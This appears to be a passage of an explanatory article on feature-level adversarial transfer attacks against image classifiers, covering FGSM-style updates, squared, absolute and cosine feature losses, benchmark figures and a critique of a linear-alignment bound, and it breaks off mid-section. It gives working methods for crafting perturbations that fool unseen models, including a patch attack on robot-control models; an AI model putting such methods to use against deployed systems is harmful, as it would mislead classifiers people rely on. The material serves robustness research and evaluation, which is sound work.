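# Feature losses in adversarial transfer attacks: how distance measure and weight affect success on unseen models

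## What is a feature-level transfer attack?

A feature-level transfer attack makes image classifiers fail without access to them. The attacker slightly changes an image to shift the numbers inside a model they can inspect, then tries the image on other models, which often misclassify it too. Researchers use the method mainly to measure how robust classifiers are. Most experiments use photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures.

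The method produces adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found a barely visible change that worked for every sample they tried, and the altered images could also fool networks with a different architecture or different training data. How often this happened varied widely. On handwritten digits, images made against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units produced an error rate of 20.3% in a similar network with 100-unit layers, but only 2.7% in a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input).

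A transfer attack exploits this carry-over. The attacker makes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose internals they can read, and then tries the finished image on an unseen model, called the victim. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the usual rules, under which the attacker has the surrogate's architecture, parameters and gradients but not the victim's, and cannot query the victim while making the image. By contrast, a white-box attacker can read the victim's internals, and a query-based attacker queries the victim repeatedly and adapts the image to its outputs.

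White-box success is the share of adversarial examples that fool the surrogate, and transfer success is the share that fool a victim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker chose, such as "aeroplane" for a picture of a dog.

An attack must limit how much it changes the image, since anyone can defeat a classifier by painting over the picture. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept $\epsilon$ to 16 or less on a scale of 255 in most of their experiments, because people see such a change as slight noise, if they notice it at all. A budget of 16/255 is still the common setting.

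### How the attacker alters the image

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to do this in a single step. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value and moves every value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the gradient's sign.

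Their explanation for why so small a change does so much damage is that its effects add up across many inputs. If a unit sums $n$ inputs multiplied by weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the effect grows with $n$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

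Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times at a smaller size. The iterative method, I-FGSM, starts from the clean image $x_0 = x$ with correct label $y$ and updates

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t}\, \ell(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate, $\ell$ is the loss on its final output, and $\alpha$ is the step size. After each step, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel value more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to that limit. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen wrong label and changes the plus sign to a minus, so that the image moves towards that label.

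Iteration makes the attack far stronger against the surrogate and often weaker against everything else. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attributed this to greed: each step follows the current gradient alone, and the image ends up in a poor local maximum that suits one model. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

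$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_{x_t}\, \ell(f(x_t), y)}{\lVert \nabla_{x_t}\, \ell(f(x_t), y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The decay factor $\mu$ controls how quickly old gradients fade, and setting $\mu = 0$ recovers I-FGSM. The division puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The total builds up mainly along directions that persist from step to step, because those that keep flipping largely cancel.

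### Where the output loss falls short

The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the problem. They collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran those of each type under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and, by default, a ResNet-50 surrogate, a widely used convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image). The budget was 16/255 and the step size 1.6/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. The victims were three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (networks that cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another) and five defended systems. The table gives the untargeted success of the two output-loss attacks on the undefended models.

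| Model | I-FGSM (%) | MI-FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ViT | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| PiT | 11.7 | 22.5 |
| Visformer | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| Swin | 15.7 | 28.1 |

The two attacks' success rates differ by 0.3 points on the surrogate but by 21.4 points on VGG-16, so near-perfect white-box success is a very poor guide to transfer. One-step FGSM fools the surrogate only 49.2% of the time, yet it beats I-FGSM on VGG-16 (54.6%) and on ViT (11.9%). These results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' description of I-FGSM as overfitting the surrogate. Momentum helps on every victim in the table, but the attack still fails to fool ViT on more than 85% of the images.

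MI-FGSM is the fairer baseline for a feature loss, because the benchmark adds momentum to attacks with modified objectives by default. Wang and colleagues' averages include the surrogate. Over the twelve victims alone, the average for I-FGSM drops from 27.7% to about 21.7%, and the average for MI-FGSM from 38.3% to about 33.1%. Their success formula also counts every image the victim gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without an attack. On one defended victim, which was trained partly on adversarial examples, the success rates are 40.0% for FGSM, 39.7% for I-FGSM and 40.6% for MI-FGSM. These rates are so close that they probably reflect the model's ordinary errors more than the attacks.

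### Features and the feature loss

An image classifier works in layers, each of which computes a block of numbers from the block before it. The features of an image $x$ at an internal layer $k$, usually written $\phi_k(x)$, are the numbers that layer computes. Features near the input respond to edges and blobs of colour, while the final layer outputs one score per class.

Feature-level attacks are motivated by the suspicion that the output loss is too closely tied to how one model separates the classes. If different models compute similar intermediate features, a change that disrupts those features should hurt all of them. This first became plausible through research unrelated to attacks. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They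 then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes. Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly, layer three lost a little accuracy, and layers four to seven lost more. In layers three to five, most of the loss came from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other, since freezing a network's own layers and retraining the rest on the same classes did similar harm. Specialisation to the original classes was the main cause only at layers six and seven.

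Middle layers therefore looked like a good target, late enough to reflect what the object is and early enough to be shared across models. However, the evidence is indirect. Yosinski and colleagues used a single architecture and tested whether features are useful for a second task, not whether small pixel changes shift two models' features in similar ways. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* gives more direct evidence, with an analysis suggesting that perturbations with a large effect on an image's mid-level features in one architecture also affect them in another.

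The feature loss is the part of the attack objective that the attacker computes from features rather than from the model's final output. Untargeted attacks of this kind fit one general form:

$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \;\; \lambda\, D\big(\phi_k(x'), \phi_k(x)\big) \;+\; \ell(f(x'), y) \;+\; \text{other terms}$$

The function $D$ measures the distance between the features of the altered image $x'$ and those of the clean image $x$. It may be squared error, absolute error, cosine distance (which depends only on the angle between the two feature vectors) or a statistical distance. The difference $\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x)$ is the feature shift. The loss weight $\lambda$ sets how much the feature distance counts relative to the output loss and any other terms, such as one that keeps the perturbation smooth. Some attacks drop every term except the feature distance, in which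 case $\lambda$ has no effect because the update uses only the sign of the gradient.

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a second image $x_g$ of the desired wrong class and reduces $D(\phi_k(x'), \phi_k(x_g))$, which brings the surrogate's features for the altered image closer to those for $x_g$. An untargeted attack can succeed by moving the features almost anywhere else, but a targeted attack has to move them to a particular place that the victim model also associates with the desired class. Both attacks keep the same signed update but use the gradient of the new objective instead of the old one.

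### History

The three attacks below set the pattern for later work. They are no longer the strongest of their kind.

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) mainly studied attacks on features, with transfer as a side issue. They took a source image and a guide image from another class, then altered the source to minimise the squared Euclidean distance between its features and the guide's, with a budget of 10 on the 255 scale. When they used a late layer of the network they attacked, none of the altered images from 100 random pairs kept the source's label, and 95% took the guide's. Other networks misclassified 54% of such images on average, though usually not with the guide's label.

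In 2018, Zhou, Hou and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent designed a feature loss to improve transfer. Their attack, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (TAP), is a full instance of the general form. It adds together the output loss, the Euclidean feature distance summed over many layers with $\lambda = 0.05$, and a smoothness term. The smoothness term is included because convolutional filters tend to average away noise that jumps from pixel to pixel. TAP also compresses large feature values before measuring distance so that a few of them do not dominate.

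Zhou and colleagues reported the victim models' accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a better attack. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, TAP cut accuracy on the related Inception-v4 to 22.1%, compared with 67.7% under plain iteration and 47.3% with momentum. With VGG-16 as surrogate, TAP lost this advantage, and accuracy on Inception-v4 was 28.1% under TAP and 24.5% under plain iteration. They attribute this to VGG-16 having fewer layers and therefore much larger gradients at the input, so a feature term helps less. Because TAP adds both a feature distance and a smoothness term, these results cannot be attributed to the feature distance alone. However, when Zhou and colleagues switched off the smoothness term, the feature term still cut accuracy substantially on ordinary models and slightly on adversarially trained ones.

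In 2019, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues at Duke University introduced the Activation Attack in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*. The attack returned to Sabour's idea of matching another image's features, but it replaced the slow optimiser with the signed momentum update and used no output loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they attacked a ResNet-50 victim from a DenseNet-121 surrogate with a budget of about 18/255. Targeted transfer succeeded 75.1% of the time, against 42.5% for targeted MI-FGSM. On ImageNet, with the same pair of architectures, the victim's error rate was 80.6% under the Activation Attack and 47.8% under MI-FGSM, but the victim chose the target label only 2.6% of the time, against 2.3% for MI-FGSM.

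These results are for the best layer, which Inkawhich and colleagues found by testing many layers against the victim model. A true transfer attacker cannot do this, but they found that the ranking of layers hardly changed from one victim to another, so an attacker could choose the layer using a stand-in model. Even with the best layer, the ImageNet figures show that an attack can be very good at stopping a model from giving the right answer but nearly useless at making it give a particular wrong one.

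### Who uses these attacks

The published work comes from people who test and defend models. Dong and colleagues presented their attack as a way to evaluate a model's robustness before it goes into service, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) suggests using transfer attacks to pick the most robust model for safety-critical uses. Transfer attacks are practical for testers because they don't need access to the internals of the model under test and can reuse one batch of altered images on any number of models.

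The resulting scores can be too high or too low, and how far to trust them is disputed. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) treats untargeted transfer at 16/255 as the commonly used protocol, then adds stricter ones to remove the overestimation caused by large distortions and the choice of objective. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that scores are too low because existing benchmarks make their images only on undefended surrogates. Letting the attacker choose a defended surrogate multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.15 on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses an undefended ResNet-50 as a surrogate, so its scores against defended victims may well be too low.

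## How do squared error, absolute error and cosine distance differ as attack losses?

Once an attacker has chosen a layer, the distance $D$ determines which feature shifts count as progress. Write $z = \phi_k(x)$ for the clean features, $z' = \phi_k(x')$ for the features of the altered image, and $u = z' - z$ for the feature shift. The three distances are

$$D_2 = \sum_i u_i^2, \qquad D_1 = \sum_i |u_i|, \qquad D_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{z \cdot z'}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert}$$

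where $\lVert z\rVert$ is the Euclidean length of $z$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Squared error and absolute error are zero only if no feature has changed, and they have no upper limit. Cosine distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Many layers end in a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and two vectors without negative entries are never more than a right angle apart. At those layers cosine distance stays at or below 1.

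Suppose the clean image has feature vector $(4,3,0)$, which has length 5. One altered image doubles every feature, and another keeps the old features and adds a new one.

| Altered features | Feature shift | Squared error | Absolute error | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| (4, 3, 5) | (0, 0, 5) | 25 | 5 | 0.293 |

By squared error the two images are equally far from the original. Absolute error puts the doubled features further away, because for a shift of given Euclidean length it grows as the shift spreads over more coordinates. By cosine distance the doubled features have not moved at all, while the other image's features have turned by 45 degrees. An exact identity links squared error to cosine distance:

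$$\lVert z' - z\rVert^2 = \big(\lVert z'\rVert - \lVert z\rVert\big)^2 + 2\,\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert\, D_{\cos}$$

The first term measures the change in length, and the second depends on the change in direction. For $(8,6,0)$, all 25 units come from length. For $(4,3,5)$, length contributes 4.3 and direction 20.7.

The three distances also depend differently on how the network represents features. Adding the same vector to $z$ and $z'$ doesn't change squared or absolute error, but it can change the angle between them, so cosine distance can depend on whether the attacker reads a layer before or after a step that subtracts a mean. Rotating the coordinate axes changes only absolute error, which therefore depends on how the network divides information among units. None of the three accounts for an object's features appearing at a neighbouring position, a weakness that *Feature Space Targeted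 Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) identifies in Euclidean distance.

### What each gradient pushes

The signed update uses the gradient of $D$ and never its value. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel value. By the chain rule, the gradient at the pixels is $J^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient of $D$ with respect to the altered features. Each entry of $g$ is thus a weight that fixes how hard, and in which direction, the attack pushes one feature. For the three distances,

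$$g_2 = 2u, \qquad g_1 = \mathrm{sign}(u), \qquad g_{\cos} = -\frac{1}{\lVert z'\rVert}\left(\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} - \cos\theta\,\frac{z'}{\lVert z'\rVert}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $z$ and $z'$. Absolute error has a kink wherever a coordinate has not moved, and software normally sets the derivative there to zero.

The cosine formula follows from the product rule, since $z'$ appears both in the dot product and in the length that divides it. Kreyssig and Woodland (2020), in *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings*, derived it for a speaker-recognition system, with an extra factor of one half because they halve the distance. The bracket removes the part of the clean direction that lies along $z'$, so the gradient is always at right angles to the current features. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025),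 in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, give the gradient's size as $\sin\theta / \lVert z'\rVert$ and show that a step along it never shortens the vector. That result holds when the step changes the vector directly. An attacker changes pixels instead, so the feature vector may become longer or shorter, and cosine distance does not measure changes in length.

The next table gives the gradients at $(4,3,5)$ and at a second point, $(5,3,4)$, where two features have moved by different amounts.

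| Altered features | Squared error | Absolute error | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 5) | (0, 0, 10) | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.057, −0.042, 0.071) |
| (5, 3, 4) | (2, 0, 8) | (1, 0, 1) | (−0.031, −0.036, 0.066) |

At $(4,3,5)$ only one feature has moved, and the gradients of squared and absolute error differ only in length. At $(5,3,4)$ they also differ in direction. Squared error pushes the third feature four times as hard as the first because it has moved four times as far, so the features that move early tend to keep moving more than the others. Absolute error pushes both equally. Neither loss pushes the second feature, which will move only as a side effect of pixel changes aimed at the others. Once it has moved, both losses push it further in the same direction, even if that strengthens the evidence for the correct class.

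Cosine distance behaves differently at both points. Its gradient raises the new feature and lowers the two that were present in the clean image, including the one that has already risen from 4 to 5. Using cosine distance as the attack loss therefore favors erasing the original features as well as adding new ones.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which attacks robot-control models by placing a visible patch in the camera's view, describes its absolute-error term as driving sparse shifts, meaning shifts in only a few features. Minimising absolute error does produce sparsity, as in a penalty on a model's parameters, but an attack maximises it. For a shift of fixed Euclidean length over $n$ features, absolute error is smallest when only one feature moves and $\sqrt{n}$ times larger when all of them move equally, so maximising it favours spreading the shift across many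 features.

### Does concentrating the push help?

Squared and absolute error belong to one family. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, maximised the $q$-norm of the feature shift, for which the weight on each feature is proportional to

$$\psi_q(u_i) = \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,|u_i|^{q-1}$$

Absolute error and squared error raise the size of each feature's change to a power $q$, with $q=1$ for absolute error and $q=2$ for squared error. As $q$ rises, the attack concentrates more on the features that have changed most. Khrulkov and Oseledets studied universal perturbations, single patterns that each fool a model when added to almost any image. They built the patterns from an early layer of VGG-19, an older convolutional network, limited pixel changes to 10 on the 255 scale, and tested them on ImageNet. The share of images whose predicted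 class changed rose with $q$ and peaked near $q=5$, so it helped to concentrate on the most-changed features more than squared error does.

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, found nearly the reverse. Their patterns altered only 5% of the pixels, but by much larger amounts. Of the six values of $q$ they tried, from 1 to 10, $q=1$ worked best on all nine models. For most models, higher values also did worse when the pattern could cover the whole image. The patches that $q=1$ produced were spread more evenly over the picture, though this doesn't mean that the changes were spread more evenly across features. Both studies compared $q$ values on the model that had supplied the features, so the results concern white-box success. Even there, the better loss depended on the model and the kind of perturbation.

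### An untargeted attack cannot start at the clean image

At the clean image, $u = 0$ and $\theta = 0$, so all three gradients are zero. The pixel gradient $J^\top g$ and its sign are then also zero, so I-FGSM returns the clean image however many steps it takes. With momentum, the update is undefined because it divides the gradient by its norm, which is zero.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), which describes a training method that makes a model's output less sensitive to small changes in its input, explains that any differentiable measure of change has zero gradient where nothing has changed, because that is its minimum. Absolute error is not differentiable there but has the same problem. Almost any small change increases it immediately, but the derivative that software returns at that point doesn't indicate which direction to move in.

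Attacks usually start from a random perturbation because the gradient of squared error is zero at the clean image. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) draws this perturbation uniformly from the range the budget allows. The noise does little harm by itself, but later gradient steps can amplify it. For a small perturbation $r$, the feature shift is roughly $Jr$, and the pixel gradient of squared error is $2J^\top J r$. Repeated multiplication by $J^\top J$ is the power method, a standard way to find the input direction that a matrix stretches most. Khrulkov and Oseledets used a generalised version which, under a limit on each pixel, replaces $r$ at every step with the sign of $J^\top \psi_q(Jr)$. This is the signed step of a feature attack that treats the network as linear.

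Kreyssig and Woodland found that a single such step from random noise raised the cosine distance by a factor of up to 10,000, and that further steps barely changed the perturbation's direction. However, their perturbations were small enough for a second-order approximation, and they limited their Euclidean length rather than the change to each input value. An image attack with a budget of 16/255 soon leaves the region where the network is approximately linear, and still needs its later steps.

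The same approximation shows how alike two of the losses are near the start. For small shifts,

$$D_{\cos} \approx \frac{\lVert u_\perp\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

where $u_\perp$ is the part of the feature shift at right angles to the clean features. This is squared error without the part along $z$, divided by a constant. If hardly any of the early shift lies along $z$, the attacker will take almost the same first steps with either loss.

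An attacker can also start from a precomputed perturbation. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) describes an earlier method, ILA, that first runs an ordinary output-loss attack such as I-FGSM. A second stage then tries to produce a large feature shift in a direction close to that of the shift from the first attack. Another solution is to add the output loss to the objective, as Zhou and colleagues did in TAP, because that loss normally has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

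Some attacks do not start with a zero gradient. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a generator, a network that outputs an altered version of any image in one pass, to reduce the cosine similarity between clean and altered features at a middle layer. An untrained generator's output already differs from its input, so the gradient is not zero. A targeted attack also avoids a zero gradient, because it measures the distance to a different image's features. It reduces this distance instead of increasing it, so the gradients change sign. The squared-error gradient is largest for the features furthest from their targets and shrinks as they approach, while the absolute-error gradient stays the same size until each feature reaches its target.

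Dropping the division by length from the cosine would also remove the problem. The gradient of the plain dot product $z \cdot z'$ with respect to the altered features $z'$ is always $z$, so an attacker who minimises it has a direction from the first step. However, the loss then depends on length again. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) notes that, in text-search models, cosine similarity keeps only the angle, whereas the gradient of a dot product can change both direction and length.

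### When a square root matters

Papers use squared error, mean squared error and Euclidean distance almost interchangeably. For one image, one layer and no other term in the objective, all three losses produce the same adversarial example from the same nonzero start. Mean squared error divides squared error by the number of features, and Euclidean distance takes its square root, which changes the gradient from $2u$ to $u/\lVert u\rVert$. These gradients all point the same way, and the signed update discards their length.

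Squared error and Euclidean distance are no longer equivalent when the attacker sums the loss over several layers. If one layer has a feature shift of length 10 and another a shift of length 1, their feature gradients have lengths 20 and 2 under squared error, so the first layer has ten times the influence before multiplication by $J$. Under Euclidean distance, both gradients have length 1. The losses also differ when the attacker sums over many images to build a universal perturbation, or adds an output loss to the objective. With an output loss, the scale of the feature term changes the effect of a given $\lambda$.

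Hu and colleagues call their Euclidean baseline "MSE-based", but their formula sums unsquared distances over all layers of the surrogate. A true squared-error loss would give more weight to the layers with the largest shifts and would generally produce different images.

### Normalising and flattening the features

Dividing each feature vector by its length before measuring the distance removes the difference between squared error and cosine distance. The identity given earlier then has no length term, and

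$$\left\lVert \frac{z'}{\lVert z'\rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}\right\rVert^2 = 2\,D_{\cos}$$

In the example, the squared error between $(4,3,0)$ and $(4,3,5)$ after normalisation is 0.586, twice their cosine distance of 0.293. Results reported for squared error on normalised features are therefore results for cosine distance. Absolute error on normalised features also ignores overall length, but it is a different loss.

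The result depends on which numbers the attacker treats as one vector. A convolutional layer computes a list of features at every position in a grid, and a vision transformer computes one for every patch. The attacker can flatten the whole block into a single long vector and take one cosine, or take a cosine at each position and add them up. For squared and absolute error this makes no difference, because both are already sums over individual features. For cosine distance it matters a great deal. If $\theta_p$ is the angle at position $p$, the flattened cosine is

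$$\cos\theta = \sum_p \frac{\lVert z_p\rVert\,\lVert z'_p\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert}\,\cos\theta_p$$

so positions with long feature vectors dominate it.

Cosine distance can be computed at each position and averaged, or computed once on the flattened feature map. If two positions have clean features $(10,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and the second turns to $(0,1)$, the averaged distance is 0.5, but the flattened distance is only 0.01. If instead the first shrinks to $(1,0)$, the averaged distance is zero and the flattened distance is 0.23. The averaged distance ignores a separate change of scale at every position, while the flattened distance ignores only a change of scale common to the whole map. The gradient of the averaged distance at each position is also inversely proportional to the length of the feature vector there, so it pushes harder on positions with short vectors.

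Hu and colleagues compared both versions with Euclidean distance. Their surrogates were image encoders from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, they attacked seven segmentation systems, which label every pixel of a picture and are all built on CLIP encoders. The table averages the systems' scores for overlap between predicted and true regions, so lower numbers mean a better attack.

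| CLIP surrogate | No attack | Euclidean distance | Cosine, flattened | Cosine by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 53.0 | 42.3 | 30.1 | 19.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 53.0 | 32.9 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Flattening weakened the attack by about 10 points with the transformer and about 1 point with the convolutional network. The formula would explain this if feature lengths vary more between the transformer's patches, but Hu and colleagues did not report those lengths. Segmentation may also exaggerate the benefit of disturbing every position, because the victim model has to label every region correctly, while an image classifier has to produce only one label.

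### What the formulas suggest about transfer

Cosine distance should have the advantage where a surrogate's features are easy to scale up. Multiplying all the clean features by the same factor increases squared and absolute error but not cosine distance, and it may do little harm to the network's accuracy. If the rest of a network consisted only of linear layers and ReLUs, with no biases, doubling every feature at a layer would double every class score and leave the predicted class unchanged. Real networks do have biases, and many rescale their features, so this is only approximately true.

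The size of cosine distance's advantage over Euclidean distance depends on how the surrogate learned its features. CLIP's training compares pictures and captions by cosine similarity, which gives the direction of feature vectors a special role. Hu and colleagues kept the same loss formulas but replaced the CLIP transformer with one of the same architecture trained to classify images. The average gap between Euclidean distance and position-by-position cosine shrank from 22.4 points to 7.6. Part of this reflects a weaker surrogate, as both attacks did less damage. But cosine's relative advantage also shrank, from 3.1 times the damage of Euclidean distance with CLIP to 1.9 times with the classifier.

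*An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (2022) reports that larger feature shifts go with higher transfer success, which counts against a loss that ignores length. Direction also matters. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* reports that, among shifts that reach equally far along a useful direction, those that stray more from it transfer worse. Lu and colleagues' attack combined absolute error with a contrastive term built on cosine similarity. In one test, the robots' task success was 61.5% under the full attack, 64.0% without absolute error and 70.8% without the cosine-based term, so removing the cosine-based term weakened the attack more.

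We cannot firmly predict from the formulas whether squared or absolute error will transfer better. Squared error concentrates the attack on the features that move most, which will transfer well if other models also rely on those features and badly if they are quirks of the surrogate. We cannot tell which is the case from $z$, $z'$ or $J$, because all three describe only the surrogate.

An attack may change more predictions by targeting a model's outputs than by causing a large shift in its features. In *CAAD 2018*, Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018) trained one generator to maximise absolute error in the features just before the last pooling layer of Inception-v3, and another with a loss on the model's two highest output probabilities. The feature loss changed the predictions of seven victim models 51% of the time on average, compared with 31% for MI-FGSM and 82% for the output loss.

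## When does a change in one model's features carry over to another's?

The distances compared so far are all between the surrogate's features. An attack transfers only if the victim's features change too, so any argument for a feature loss needs some link between the two models. Lu and colleagues, who attack robot-control models with a visible patch, propose a simple link in which the victim's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's.

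### The linear-alignment argument

Write $\phi^s(x)$ and $\phi^v(x)$ for the features that the surrogate and the victim compute from image $x$, each a list of $d$ numbers. The assumption is that one fixed matrix $A$ satisfies, for every image,

$$\phi^v(x) = A\,\phi^s(x) + e(x)$$

The residual $e(x)$ is whatever the linear map misses. It may be large, but it must not change by more than some length $\eta$ when the attacker alters the image. If $u$ is the surrogate's feature shift and $v$ is the victim's, then

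$$\lVert v\rVert \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}\lVert u\rVert - \eta$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $A$, the smallest factor by which $A$ can scale the length of a vector. With $\sigma_{\min} = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$, a shift of length 10 in the surrogate forces a shift of at least 4 in the victim.

The proof starts by subtracting the clean image's equation from the altered image's, which gives $v = Au + (e(x') - e(x))$. The residual's change has length at most $\eta$, so $\lVert v\rVert \ge \lVert Au\rVert - \eta$ by the triangle inequality. By the definition of $\sigma_{\min}$, $\lVert Au\rVert \ge \sigma_{\min}\lVert u\rVert$.

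To support the assumption, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map from the surrogate's features to the victim's. The $R^2$ was about 0.654, so the map accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variance in the victim's features. They also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each model's feature space, along which the two sets of features are most correlated. The strongest correlations were close to 1.

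The attack by Lu and colleagues also works best on models closely related to the surrogate, as the argument implies. They trained a patch on simulated scenes using OpenVLA, an open robot-control model. The patch cut average task success from 98.25% to 5.75% on a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. On $\pi_0$, which has a different architecture and different training data, success fell only from 92% to 86%. They report a single $R^2$ rather than one per victim, so we cannot check whether alignment explains the difference.

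### What the bound leaves open

Lu and colleagues use the result to justify maximising absolute error. Their version for that distance is

$$\lVert v\rVert_1 \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert u\rVert_1 - \eta$$

The proposition gives no reason to prefer absolute error to other distance measures. Its absolute-error version follows from the Euclidean version because the absolute error of a shift in $d$ dimensions lies between the shift's Euclidean length and $\sqrt d$ times that length. An attacker could justify any other norm in the same way, since in a fixed number of dimensions every norm is within a constant factor of every other. An attacker could also justify cosine distance. If the surrogate's feature vector $z$ turns by an angle $\theta$ of up to 90 degrees, the shift must have length at least $\lVert z\rVert \sin\theta$, so the Euclidean bound applies.

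The guarantee for absolute error is also very weak. With 1,024 features and a smallest singular value of 0.1, the factor in front of $\lVert u\rVert_1$ is $0.1/32$, or about 0.003. The $\sqrt d$ can't be removed in general, because some rotations turn a shift spread evenly over all 1,024 features into a shift of one feature, which divides the absolute error by exactly 32.

A more serious problem is that the bound describes only the worst case. Suppose $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$ and there is no residual, so the victim's first feature equals the surrogate's and its second is one hundredth of the surrogate's.

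| Surrogate's shift | Its length | Victim's shift | Its length | Guaranteed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | (10, 0) | 10 | 0.1 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Squared error and absolute error both give the two shifts the same score, but one carries over to the victim in full and the other almost disappears. Replacing a shift of $(3,0)$ with $(0,10)$ more than triples the surrogate's shift but cuts the victim's from 3 to 0.1.

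Lu and colleagues conclude that a larger surrogate shift necessarily brings a larger victim shift, provided that $\sigma_{\min}$ is not small and the residual is modest. However, a larger surrogate shift necessarily raises only the guaranteed minimum of the victim's shift, and the actual shift can still shrink. For example, with $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)$ and no residual, changing the surrogate's shift from $(3,0)$ to $(0,5)$ increases its length from 3 to 5 but reduces the victim's from 3 to 2.5.

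The evidence for alignment cannot rule out such cases, because neither statistic measures $\sigma_{\min}$. Canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible linear map, however much it shrinks some directions. In the example with $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$, every canonical correlation is 1, and so is $R^2$. Both statistics also describe how features vary across inputs, whereas the assumption concerns how they change when an attacker searches for a damaging change to a single image. An $R^2$ of 0.654 leaves about a third of the victim's variance in the residual. If an attack changes that residual by more than $\sigma_{\min}\lVert u\rVert$, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

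The guarantee also fails when the victim has fewer features than the surrogate, because $A$ must then map some nonzero shifts to zero. Even a large shift in the victim's features may not change its prediction, for example if the shift only scales them all up.

### Changing the features directly

Some experiments seem to be evidence against feature-level attacks in general. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input, from representation-space attacks, which add numbers directly to a model's features before the remaining layers run. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer, but that representation-space attacks do not unless the models' internal representations happen to align.

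One study trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, differing only in random seed. It then searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. The perturbation was optimised on one, three, five or seven networks at once, with budgets from 0.25 to 1.0, and applied either to the pixels or to the features at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9.

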